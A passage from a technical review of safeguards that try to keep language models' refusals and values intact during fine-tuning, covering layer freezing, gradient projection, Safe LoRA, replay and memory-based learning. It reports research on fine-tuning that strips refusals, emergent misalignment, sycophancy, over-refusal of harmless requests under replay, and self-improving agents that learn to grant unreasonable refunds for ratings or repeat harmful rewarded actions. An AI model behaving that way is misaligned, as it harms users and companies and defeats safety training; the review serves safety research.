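Refusals returned abruptly as patching moved to deeper layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, patching layer 12 gave a refusal rate of at most 5%, while patching layer 15 gave 77% to 91%. The researchers define the transition depth, ℓ\*, as the shallowest layer they measured at which patching gives at least half the refusal rate achieved by patching the last layer.

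The transition came about halfway up the network in four of the models, two-thirds of the way up in Qwen2.5-14B, and four-fifths in Yi-1.5-9B. Its average position was the same after 50 harmful examples as after 100. In a control on Llama, clean activations from a harmless prompt restored at most 10% of refusals, so the recovery depended on what the activations represented.

### Freezing up to the transition depth

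Freezing every layer up to ℓ\* to keep it clean did not preserve refusals, even though clean activations at ℓ\* can bring them back. When Lee and colleagues froze those layers and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples, no model then refused more than 4% of harmful requests.

As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe, as a range over three runs.

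| Model | Layers frozen | Nothing frozen | Layers up to ℓ\* frozen | As many frozen at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

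Freezing therefore had a benefit that the refusal rate does not measure, and the control shows that it mattered which layers were frozen. With the layers up to ℓ\* frozen, 30% of answers were safe despite containing no stock refusal phrase, compared with 7% when nothing was frozen. Two-thirds of those safe answers included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, Llama repeated the request and added that this is "highly illegal and unethical". Even so, five of the six models gave mostly unsafe answers.

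Freezing the bands of layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had published did no better at preserving refusals. After training on 100 harmful examples, their four models refused between 0% and 19% of requests, about as many as when Lee and colleagues froze an equally wide band higher up. These later tests do not refute the original results with ordinary data, because all their training sets contained harmful examples. In describing the original tests, Lee and colleagues mention only ordinary data and data with hidden triggers, while Baek also lists harmful data.

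### The damage moves to later layers

Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on the models they had trained with frozen layers. In Llama with layers 0 to 17 frozen, clean activations no longer restored refusals at layers 18, 21 or 24, only at layer 27 or 28. With layers 0 to 23 frozen, clean activations restored refusals only at layer 29 or 30.

Some of this shift is automatic, because frozen layers are identical in the original and damaged models. Patching them changes nothing, so the transition has to come after them. It could have come in the very next layer, but it came about ten layers above the frozen part in Llama and two to nine layers above it in the other five models. When the researchers froze only layers 0 to 5 of Llama, which left the original site free to change, the transition stayed at layer 15.

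Patching in the opposite direction supports the same conclusion. The researchers took activations from layer 28 of the Llama model trained with layers 0 to 17 frozen and inserted them into the original model, whose refusal rate fell from over 90% to zero. Activations from a model trained on harmless data left the rate at 78% to 85%.

Freezing every layer except the last protected some models. OLMo-2-13B still refused 90% to 96% of harmful requests, and Llama Guard flagged none of its answers as unsafe. OLMo-2-7B refused 66% to 73%, and the other four models refused 13% or less.

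### Why locating a behaviour does not protect it

Patching identifies the layers in which one round of training did damage. Freezing those layers protects the model only if training could not have done the same damage through other layers, and patching does not test that.

Suppose a model refuses whenever u + v is greater than 1, where u depends on the early layers and v on the late ones. Both start at 1. Training on harmful examples lowers u to −0.4 and v to 0.9, for a total of 0.5, so the model complies. Restoring u to 1 raises the total to 1.9 and makes the model refuse again, so a researcher can correctly conclude that the important damage was in the early layers. The developer then freezes u at 1 and repeats the training, which lowers v to −0.5. The total is again 0.5, and the model complies.

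The early layers compute something that refusals need, both in this example and apparently in Llama, but the late layers can cancel it. Similarly, in knowledge editing, the layer where tracing locates a fact is not always the best one to edit. To find out whether a freeze protects refusals, developers have to repeat the training with those layers frozen, using the kinds of data they expect the model to learn from.

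### A few harmful examples by accident

Freezing worked much better when harmful data was scarce. To simulate a customer whose data accidentally includes some harmful material, Lee and colleagues trained Llama on sets of 100 examples, most of them ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model refused after this training.

| Harmful share of the data | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | As many frozen at the other end |
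|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

At 5%, the model kept most of its refusals and still learned the task. This is useful for learning after deployment, when harmful examples may arrive unnoticed.

However, every set had 100 examples, so the experiment cannot show whether the share or the number of harmful examples matters. When the researchers trained Llama on harmful examples alone, freezing worked with ten examples but failed with 25, which suggests that the number matters. If so, a model that learns from 10,000 examples could stop refusing harmful requests even if only 1% of the examples are harmful. The number of harmful examples at which freezing fails also varies between models. With 25 harmful examples and no others, freezing kept the refusal rate at 95% to 98% in OLMo-2-7B, but only at 21% to 52% in Tulu.

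### Training only the later layers

Freezing early layers may also limit how far a bad lesson spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. The two rates were closely related:

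Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so it reduced the spread of unsafe advice only by weakening the lesson.

The slope, β, depended on which layers could change. For medicine and home repairs, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If α is −1 in both cases and the model gives unsafe medical advice 98% of the time, it would give unsafe advice about home repairs about 62% of the time with the steeper slope and 41% with the shallower one.

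The real lines can also differ in α, so Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of models that had learned the unsafe advice almost equally well. Overall, models trained in the last three layers gave unsafe advice on other subjects less often than those trained in the first three, but the median difference was only 2 percentage points. It was 28 points among pairs that had learned the unsafe advice well, meaning that both models gave it at least half the time in the training subject.

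The choice of layers made no such difference for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. Models trained to agree with false claims about law or medicine did so about as often on other subjects, whichever layers were trained. If clinicians' conversations taught the hospital's assistant to give in too easily, restricting training to later layers would probably not stop that behavior from spreading to other subjects.

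These results are compatible with the damage moving to later layers, since both studies found that late layers can learn bad behaviour on their own. Lee and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests and tested them on more such requests, while Mukherjee and colleagues looked at how far a lesson spread beyond its subject. Freezing early layers may therefore limit how far a harmful lesson spreads without stopping the model from learning it. That could also explain why freezing worked with only a few harmful examples, because a model has to generalise further from five examples than from 100. Neither study tested this.

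Mukherjee and colleagues also found that locating a behaviour in a model did not show them how to control it. When they added a direction for unsafe advice to the activations of Qwen2.5-14B, one layer at a time, they got the most unsafe advice from the middle layers. But when they trained layers at different depths, the spread of unsafe advice to other subjects did not change consistently with depth.

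### What freezing costs in learning

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) argues that freezing safety-critical weights inherently limits how well a model can adapt. In Lee and colleagues' test with 5% harmful data, freezing the early layers reduced learning only slightly, as measured by the model's error in predicting reference answers it had not seen. Training cut this error from 1.94 to between 1.44 and 1.53 with nothing frozen, and to between 1.52 and 1.56 with layers 0 to 17 frozen. The error fell further, to between 1.35 and 1.37, in the control, where those early layers could learn and the later ones could not, so the layers that the safeguard freezes were the better ones for learning this task.

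If the unfrozen layers can learn a new task nearly as well as the whole network, they may also be able to learn to stop refusing. When Lee and colleagues let all the weights in Llama's unfrozen layers change during training, freezing layers 0 to 17 hardly affected how well the model learned the harmful examples.

Training only the later layers can also make useful skills generalize less. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. The improvement carried over less when the training changed later layers, as had happened with unsafe advice. The hospital's assistant needs to use the new dose in practical tasks as well as state it when asked. If facts behave like this reading skill, an assistant updated only in its last few layers could still state the dose but be less likely to use it.

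## Tests of confining updates to chosen directions

Freezing some layers fails to protect refusals when training can remove them through the other layers. Another safeguard lets every layer change but removes the part of each update that would weaken safety. It has preserved refusals well when the new data was harmless and the developer kept re-estimating which update directions to protect. When the data contained harmful examples, training again on old safety examples worked better.

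### How projection works

The developer collects examples of the behaviour to protect, such as refusals, and calculates the gradients they produce. The main directions of those gradients form the protected subspace. At each training step, the developer calculates the gradient on the new data, subtracts the part that lies in the subspace, and updates the weights with the rest. A version that needs less compute trains the model normally and subtracts the part in the subspace only once, from the finished update, much as AlphaEdit does to protect facts.

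With one protected direction u, of length 1, the gradient g becomes

g′ = g − (g · u)u.

If u is (1, 0) and g is (0.6, 0.8), then g · u is 0.6 and g′ is (0, 0.8), so training changes only the second weight.

According to the theory of curved trajectories, the sensitive direction may turn as the model learns. Suppose it turns by 10 degrees towards the update, to about (0.98, 0.17). The update (0, 0.8) then has a component of 0.8 × sin 10°, or about 0.14, along the new direction. Without any projection the component would be 0.73, so the outdated projection still removes most of it. But if nobody re-estimates the direction, these small remaining components can add up over thousands of steps.

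Some methods subtract only when the new task and safety conflict. Let s be the gradient of the safety loss. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) changes the task gradient only if g · s is negative, which means that a step on the new task would increase the safety loss:

g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²)s.

If s is (1, 0), the method leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, because a step based on it helps both goals, but changes (−0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). It then adds a multiple of s so that the step also improves safety. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports conflicts in a large fraction of training steps. It randomly chooses which of the two gradients to correct, so that the same goal's gradient isn't corrected every time.

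### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, make one correction after training and need no safety examples. They subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version, and assume that the difference, V, contains the directions of safety. Safe LoRA keeps the part of the update that lies in those directions and discards the rest:

ΔW′ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ ΔW.

It does this only in the layers where the projection would change the update's direction most.

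In one test, Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The quality of its summaries, measured by word overlap with reference summaries, rose from 34% to 51%, but its attack success rate rose from 3% to 45%. Using Safe LoRA to project the updates in seven layers, about 11% of the total, cut the attack success rate to 9% and left summary quality at 50%. In another test, with Alpaca as the training data, Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate from 87% to 7%.

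Training on the 100 harmful examples alone raised the attack success rate to 96%, and projecting every layer brought it back to 3.03%, exactly the original model's rate. The score for general conversation was 6.34 out of 10, against 6.31 for the original. This looks even better than the previous result but may be less meaningful, because a model would also score like this if projection had erased nearly everything it learned.

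The mathematics makes that plausible. For this result, Hsu and colleagues replaced the exact projection with a faster formula, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which also rescales the update. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, the average scaling factor across all directions is ‖V‖/4,096. That factor would be 1 only if V's entries were about 1 in size, and the weights in these models are typically a few hundredths. A typical update would therefore almost vanish, though one that lies mostly in V's strongest directions would shrink less.

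Projecting a layer may therefore be close to deleting what LoRA learned there. This could still be useful because the other layers evidently kept the skill in the summary test, but the benefit would come from choosing the right layers rather than the right directions. Deleting the update in the same seven layers would be a good control. The evidence that alignment directions are not specific to safety also casts doubt on whether V isolates safety.

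### Safe LoRA on tasks with checkable answers

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* compared Safe LoRA with ordinary LoRA on four models and four tasks. For LoRA, the researchers chose the most accurate version of each model across several training settings. For Safe LoRA, they chose both the most accurate version and the one with the fewest harmful answers. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the share of harmful answers.

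| Model and task | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, math | 45.9%, 5.1% | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Llama 8B, science | 48.1%, 5.1% | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen 4B, math | 57.7%, 27.0% | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
| Qwen 8B, science | 23.7%, 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

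The safest Llama model learned hardly any math, but the most accurate one kept nearly all of the improvement and gave less than half as many harmful answers as ordinary LoRA. Safe LoRA can therefore make a model safer without blocking most of its learning. On science questions, however, it made two of the models both less accurate and more harmful.

The fairest comparison is between the most accurate versions, because the researchers chose both in the same way. Models with Safe LoRA gave fewer harmful answers in 11 of these 16 comparisons, and in five of the 11 they lost no accuracy. Some of the differences may not reflect safety, because models trained to answer with a single letter or word sometimes did the same when asked for something harmful, and the automatic judge often labelled those meaningless replies unsafe.

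*SafeMERGE* (2025) found that an off-the-shelf chat model was not a sufficient safety reference for Qwen-2. *CSULoRA* (2026) still uses a safety subspace but weakens the parts of an update outside it instead of deleting them. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* instead changes how the model represents its weights, to separate the parts that matter for safety from those that learn the task.

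### Projection in the opposite direction

The most careful test of projecting every gradient protects general ability while a model learns safety, which is the reverse of the hospital's problem. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate one gradient from examples of helpful answers and another from examples of truthful ones. They turn these into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix U, and change each safety gradient to

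g′ = g − U(Uᵀg).

A small step Δ changes the loss on the helpful examples by approximately h · Δ, where h is the gradient of that loss, so a step perpendicular to h barely changes the loss. Sun and colleagues prove that g′ improves safety fastest among all steps that meet this condition for both sets of examples. The guarantee holds only for those examples and for very small steps.

Ordinary safety training in two stages raised Qwen2.5-7B's StrongReject score from 44.8% to 95.5%, but cut its score for following instructions from 64.3% to 51.9%. With projection, the scores were 97.1% and 64.0%, so the model kept almost all of its ability to follow instructions without learning less about safety. Projection did not protect all of the model's abilities, though, as its MMLU score fell from 73.5% to 70.6%, slightly lower than after ordinary safety training.

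Sun and colleagues also tested what happens when the protected directions go out of date. They trained a model with direct preference optimisation and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where the original model scored 3.3%. Training without projection reduced accuracy to 1.6%. Projection resulted in 3.4% when the directions were re-estimated every five steps, but 1.5% when they were never re-estimated. The model trained with outdated directions still scored highest on MMLU, so the harm from outdated directions depends on the ability being tested. Re-estimation also takes time. In a separate test with training by imitation, training took 2 hours 56 minutes with the method and 1 hour 49 minutes without it.

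The hospital could reverse the roles and protect refusals while the assistant learns the dose. But a model that is nearly certain to refuse has almost no safety gradient, so the developer may have little from which to estimate a direction until the refusals begin to weaken. This is another reason to keep re-estimating the direction.

### Replay, penalties and merging

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety as an earlier task that a model might forget, and test standard methods for reducing forgetting. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, then trained it with LoRA on math problems, film-review sentiment, or programming.

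**Replay** mixes old safety examples into the new training. Dark Experience Replay, or DER, stores harmful requests together with the scores that the safe model gave to possible next words. It then minimises

new-task loss + λ‖current scores − stored scores‖².

Refresh Learning also replays examples, but it makes the model partly unlearn before learning from each batch, so that the model does not memorise old material too rigidly. A-GEM also stores safety examples, but uses them only to calculate the gradient s for the conditional projection described above.

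**Penalties** discourage change without replaying anything. Elastic Weight Consolidation, or EWC, minimises

new-task loss + ½λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢˢᵃᶠᵉ)²,

where θᵢˢᵃᶠᵉ is a weight's value after safety training and Fᵢ is its Fisher information for safety. EWC considers each weight separately, which can make it too strict. If refusals depend only on a + b, raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 does no harm, but EWC penalises both changes. Learning without Forgetting, or LwF, penalises changes in the model's final activations on the new task's own text, so it needs no safety examples.

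**Merging** combines versions of the model after training. For each weight, MagMax compares the total change from the base model after safety training with the total change after training on the new task, and keeps the larger. If safety training moved a weight by 0.3 and math training then reduced the total change to 0.2, MagMax uses 0.3, multiplied by an overall scaling factor.

The table gives the attack success rate, then the score on the new task.

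| Method | Math | Sentiment | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0%, 24.8% | 6.2%, 95.4% | 46.4%, 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5%, 22.0% | 0.7%, 94.4% | 0.5%, 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2%, 22.0% | 0.2%, 87.3% | 0.0%, 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9%, 22.6% | 1.6%, 95.4% | 0.4%, 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8%, 23.8% | 1.6%, 92.2% | 8.7%, 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7%, 20.4% | 2.1%, 94.5% | 4.3%, 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0%, 22.8% | 2.2%, 90.4% | 9.3%, 14.6% |

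A-GEM has the best results of the projection methods. It kept nearly all refusals and matched ordinary fine-tuning on sentiment and programming. Guo and colleagues found that choosing training examples that conflict little with safety was not enough. A-GEM goes further by checking for conflict throughout training, so it can catch conflicts that appear only after the model has started to change.

### When the new data contains harmful examples

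Alssum and colleagues then made a tenth of the new data harmful. The attack success rate rose to 16.6% on math and 15.0% on sentiment with A-GEM, compared with 2.3% and 5.9% with DER. It was 24.4% and 72.4% with Safe LoRA, and 76.7% and 78.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues attribute A-GEM's weakness to the direct conflict between harmful examples and safety. Projection also cannot repair harmful changes that get past it, whereas replay keeps pushing the model back towards its old answers.

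LwF's low attack success rates in this test may be a copying error, because the paper lists the same rates for it with clean data on all three tasks. When 20% of the math data was harmful, LwF's rate was 55.6%, while DER's was only 4.8% even when 30% was harmful. DER also needed few stored examples. With 10% of the math data harmful, cutting them from 250 to 50 raised its rate from 2.3% to 3.5%.

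DER's main drawback was excessive caution. Models trained with it refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. With DER, the hospital's assistant might keep refusing to name a lethal dose but also refuse to tell a doctor the new maximum dose.

### Blocking a persona

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to stop bad financial advice from making Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned on unrelated questions. Nadaf first ran the model on the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Differences in the activations over the answers' words therefore came from the prompt's description of the writer. The main differences gave a subspace of at most four directions, out of 5,120, in each of three layers.

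Nadaf then removed this subspace during training, either from the activations or from the weight gradient. The gradient tests trained fewer of the model's matrices, so they have their own baseline.

| Change during training | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Bad financial advice learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 90% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89% |
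| None, fewer matrices trained | 26.7% | 80% |
| Persona subspace removed from weight gradient | 26.6% | 82% |
| Only persona subspace kept in weight gradient | 11.5% | 51% |

Removing the subspace from the activations during training prevented the broad misalignment. Nadaf lifted the block before testing, so the result reflects what the weights had learned. Removing the same subspace from the weight gradient had no effect. One likely reason is the problem Peng and colleagues raised. Changes elsewhere in the network can alter a matrix's input, so even unchanged weights can write something different into the subspace. A direction that describes a behaviour in the activations is therefore not necessarily the one to block in the weights.

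The successful block also wiped out the narrow lesson. That lesson was bad conduct, and the judge scored it on the same scale as the broad misalignment, so anything that made the model better behaved overall would have lowered both scores. Nadaf cannot tell whether the block removed something specific to misalignment or the model's capacity to represent any bad character. The random subspace is a useful control, but it matched the blocked subspace only in its number of directions and probably carried much less of the model's activity. Nadaf ran no control matched on activity, and all the results come from one model.

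### Better aim or less learning

A safeguard that stopped all learning would preserve a model's values perfectly, so a developer has to compare any safeguard with ordinary training that has taught the model equally much. Suppose ordinary training teaches the hospital's assistant to give the new dose in 90% of tests but cuts the share of patients it warns from 95% to 60%. With a safeguard, the assistant gives the new dose in 70% of tests and warns 85% of patients. The developer should also stop ordinary training early, when the assistant gives the new dose in 70% of tests. If it still warns 84% of patients at that point, the safeguard has mostly just reduced learning. If it warns only 65%, the safeguard preserves warnings that ordinary training loses while teaching the same amount.

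A second control would remove a random subspace that contains the same share of the update. Matching only the number of directions is not enough, because removing a few strong directions can shorten an update far more than removing the same number of random ones.

The choice of task also matters. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty on changes to the model's answer probabilities. In Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad legal advice, the penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions from 25.3% to 2.2%. The researchers then trained the model on arithmetic with swapped symbols, where a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary training raised accuracy to 30–38% on the three levels with swapped symbols, but with the penalty it stayed at 0% or 1%.

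The same penalty did not interfere with teaching the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language it could barely use. It blocked learning only when the new answers contradicted answers the model already gave. The hospital's guideline also contradicts an old answer, so a test on unrelated new material could badly overstate how well the assistant would learn the guideline under a penalty.

Adding well-chosen examples avoided this problem. Kaczér and colleagues picked ordinary questions and answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. They left out refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent. Adding these examples at a rate of 5% cut emergent misalignment by an average of 94%, and the model learned the swapped symbols about as well as with ordinary training. Each score comes from a single run.

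By these standards, A-GEM on clean data is the clearest case of well-targeted protection, because on two tasks it matched ordinary training and still kept almost all refusals. The results for EWC on programming and the safest Llama model on math mostly reflect reduced learning. DER is harder to judge because Alssum and colleagues' tables omit the scores before training on the new task. It scored only one to three points lower than ordinary training, but that gap could be a small part of what the model would have learned or most of it.

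A well-aimed method, like a certificate, protects only the behaviour that its developer specifies. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, that behaviour was refusal. The hospital could also store warnings meant for patients at home, since it knows that the new guideline puts them at risk, but it would have to think of every behaviour it wanted to protect before the update.

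## Tests of storing new knowledge outside the core weights

A developer who freezes layers or confines updates is still training the network that holds the model's values. The developer can instead leave that network unchanged and store new knowledge elsewhere, such as in an added table, a second model or a file of notes. These methods can preserve most of what a model already knows. But agents that keep notes on their work can become much less safe without any change to their weights, because the notes also affect what they do.

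### Memory layers and sparse memory fine-tuning

A memory layer is a network layer with a large table of entries, of which the model reads only a few for any input. Each entry has a key, which determines when the model reads it, and a value, which is what the entry contributes. The layer turns its input into a query, finds the keys that match best, and combines their values:

output = Σ pᵢvᵢ.

Here vᵢ is the value of entry i, and pᵢ is its weight, which is larger for closer matches. Changing one entry affects only the inputs that read it, whereas changing a weight in an ordinary layer can affect every answer, because every weight there helps process every word.

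Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of one middle layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million entries. They found that training every entry a new text reads still causes forgetting, because some entries do general work such as handling grammar. They therefore update only the entries that the new text uses unusually often. To find them, they use TF-IDF, a formula from document search that picks out the words most distinctive of a document:

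score(i) = c(i) / Σc(j) × log((B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)).

c(i) is the number of times the new batch of text reads entry i, and Σc(j) is the batch's total number of reads. B is the number of background batches, in this case 1,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text, and b(i) is the number of those that read entry i at least once.

Suppose a batch about the hospital's drug makes 1,000 reads, 40 of entry X and 10 of entry Y. X also appears in 900 of the background batches, while Y appears in only 4. With natural logarithms, X scores 0.04 × ln(1,001/901), or about 0.004, and Y scores 0.01 × ln(1,001/5), or about 0.053. Y therefore ranks higher as a place to store the new dose, even though X gets more reads in the batch. The method trains the values of the highest-scoring entries, 500 of them when the model learns single facts, and freezes everything else for that step.

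Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% after LoRA, and by 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught it the new facts equally well. They also varied the settings of all three methods, and sparse memory fine-tuning gave the best combinations of learning and forgetting, which shows that it doesn't forget less merely because it learns less. They used a different optimiser for the sparse method, but it still forgot less when all three used the same one.

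The model forgot significantly more when Lin and colleagues used the trivia questions themselves as the background text. A developer could try to protect refusals by adding harmful requests to the background, which would lower the scores of the entries the model reads for those requests, but this is untested. The hospital's warnings would be harder to protect than unrelated knowledge. The model probably reads many of the same entries for a drug's warning as for its new dose, and ordinary text rarely uses those entries, so the method would tend to choose them.

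### Adding memory to an existing model

Most released models have no memory layers. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small, already trained model, by replacing parts of three layers and training the replacements until the model worked again. They also tried a second rule for choosing which memory entries to update, which compares an entry's share of the reads in the new text with its share in background text. The rule that caused less forgetting varied by dataset.

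In a follow-up, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, the same group (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) kept the original layers and added the memory beside them. They trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions with four options each. The table shows its accuracy on that exam and on general trivia, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. The memory results are for the second rule.

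| Method | Medical exam | Trivia | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory added beside layers | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Memory in place of layers | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The added memory preserved the model's other abilities, but the model gained only 2.5 points on the exam, about half as much as with LoRA. With the original TF-IDF rule, it gained 0.2 points. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how much the model had forgotten when it had gained 2.5 points with LoRA, so this result is weaker evidence of well-aimed protection than the original result.

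The preparation might also affect safety. Before teaching the exam, Gupta and colleagues trained the new memory on 50,000 answers from a general collection of assistant conversations. In earlier experiments, training on general helpful answers often weakened refusals. The core weights stayed fixed here, but the memory's output feeds into every later layer. The researchers checked for damage only on trivia and text prediction.

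### A second model that holds the knowledge

Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, train new knowledge into a separate memory model, which the main model queries. A generator model turns a collection of documents into questions and answers. It extracts facts, merges related ones, and rewrites any question that makes no sense without its source. It then adds questions that require identifying something from a description, and others that require combining information from several documents. The memory model learns to answer these questions without seeing the documents.

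The main model breaks a user's request into simpler questions for the memory model, identifies the person or thing the request is about, and queries the memory model for further details. The main model's weights never change, so it can be a commercial model that outsiders can't retrain. With Gemini 3 Flash as the main model, MeMo answered 53.6% of questions about books and film scripts correctly, compared with 26.6% for the best document-search method. With a Qwen model as the main model, MeMo scored slightly below the best search method on a set of research questions, 54.2% to 56.1%.

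The hospital would lose the main advantage of a document, because staff cannot open the memory model and delete the old dose. Adding knowledge is also awkward. Quek and colleagues split the books and scripts into two groups, trained a memory model on each and merged the two. This took a third less computation than retraining on everything when the second group arrived, but accuracy with Gemini fell from 53.6% to 34.5%. They acknowledge that MeMo can make it harder to trace an answer to its source, and that someone could train a memory model on misinformation or harmful content.

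### Facts in an explicit store

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Memories*, keep new facts in a readable form. Their system combines a frozen language model with two trained memory modules, which stay fixed after training, and a store to which anyone can append a question, its answer and a record of the source. For each new question, the system retrieves the closest entry, and a small classifier called a gate estimates whether the stored answer is correct. If the gate accepts the entry, the probability of the next piece of text is

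p = 0.2 · p(model) + 0.8 · p(store),

where p(store) gives all its probability to the next piece of the stored answer. That piece always has a probability of at least 0.8, so a system that picks the likeliest text copies the stored answer exactly. If the gate rejects the entry, the model and its fixed modules answer without it.

Lu and colleagues started with an empty store and added 200 facts that the system had got wrong, separately for a Llama model and a Mistral model. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.5% to 100% and 99.5%. Of 400 answers that had previously been right, one changed. The Llama system had correctly given 2017 as the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name*, but now gave a date in 2018. The questions about new facts had the same wording as the entries, so the test doesn't show how well the system handles rewordings. Lu and colleagues expect more wrong matches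 as the store grows.

This design doesn't change the model's weights, but it can bypass the behaviour they produce because the system ends its reply when the stored answer ends. If the hospital's entry contained only the new maximum dose, a patient at home who asked for it would get the number without the warning the model might have added. The design is meant for short factual answers, and a medical assistant would need to let the model write its own reply around the entry.

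### Forgetting facts is not losing values

None of these papers measured refusals or tested whether a model would lie or give in to pressure from a user. The closest test was TruthfulQA, which Lu and colleagues used. Scores rose from 32.1 to 35.1 for Mistral and from 25.6 to 28.0 for Llama. But TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, which depends mostly on what the model knows.

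A model that remembers old facts has not necessarily kept its values. When Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model with LoRA on harmless examples, it kept most of its general knowledge but lost many of its refusals. Sparse memory fine-tuning may well protect refusals better than LoRA because it changes fewer of the weights that every input uses, but researchers would have to test that directly.

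### Agents that learn from their own notes

More direct evidence on safety comes from agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools. Many agents keep notes on past tasks and read the relevant ones before starting a new one. What such an agent does depends on three things:

action = f(weights, request, notes).

Fixing the weights leaves the notes free to change, so the same request can lead to a different action next month.

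Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call it misevolution when an agent's efforts to improve itself lead to unintended harmful behaviour. In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on a set of software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it for harmful code with and without these summaries in its prompt. Adding the summaries lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the summaries, about a quarter of the requests led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

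In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models 40 short cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback, even though those actions now harmed the user or the company. Without the records, no model did anything unsafe. In one medical case, the records led Gemini 2.5 Pro to offer reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. The researchers wrote the records by hand to elicit this behavior, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

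They also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, and tested it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when safety suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. Ten requests per test are too few to measure the collapse precisely, but the result shows that a safety check can become outdated after a single conversation.

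The record of that refund accurately described what the agent had done and how the customer had responded, but the model learned from it that ratings were worth pursuing at the company's expense. A filter that checked only whether notes were true would have kept the record.

Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write small programs and save them for later use. One agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. In 25 cases designed to expose such risks, eight models behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average.

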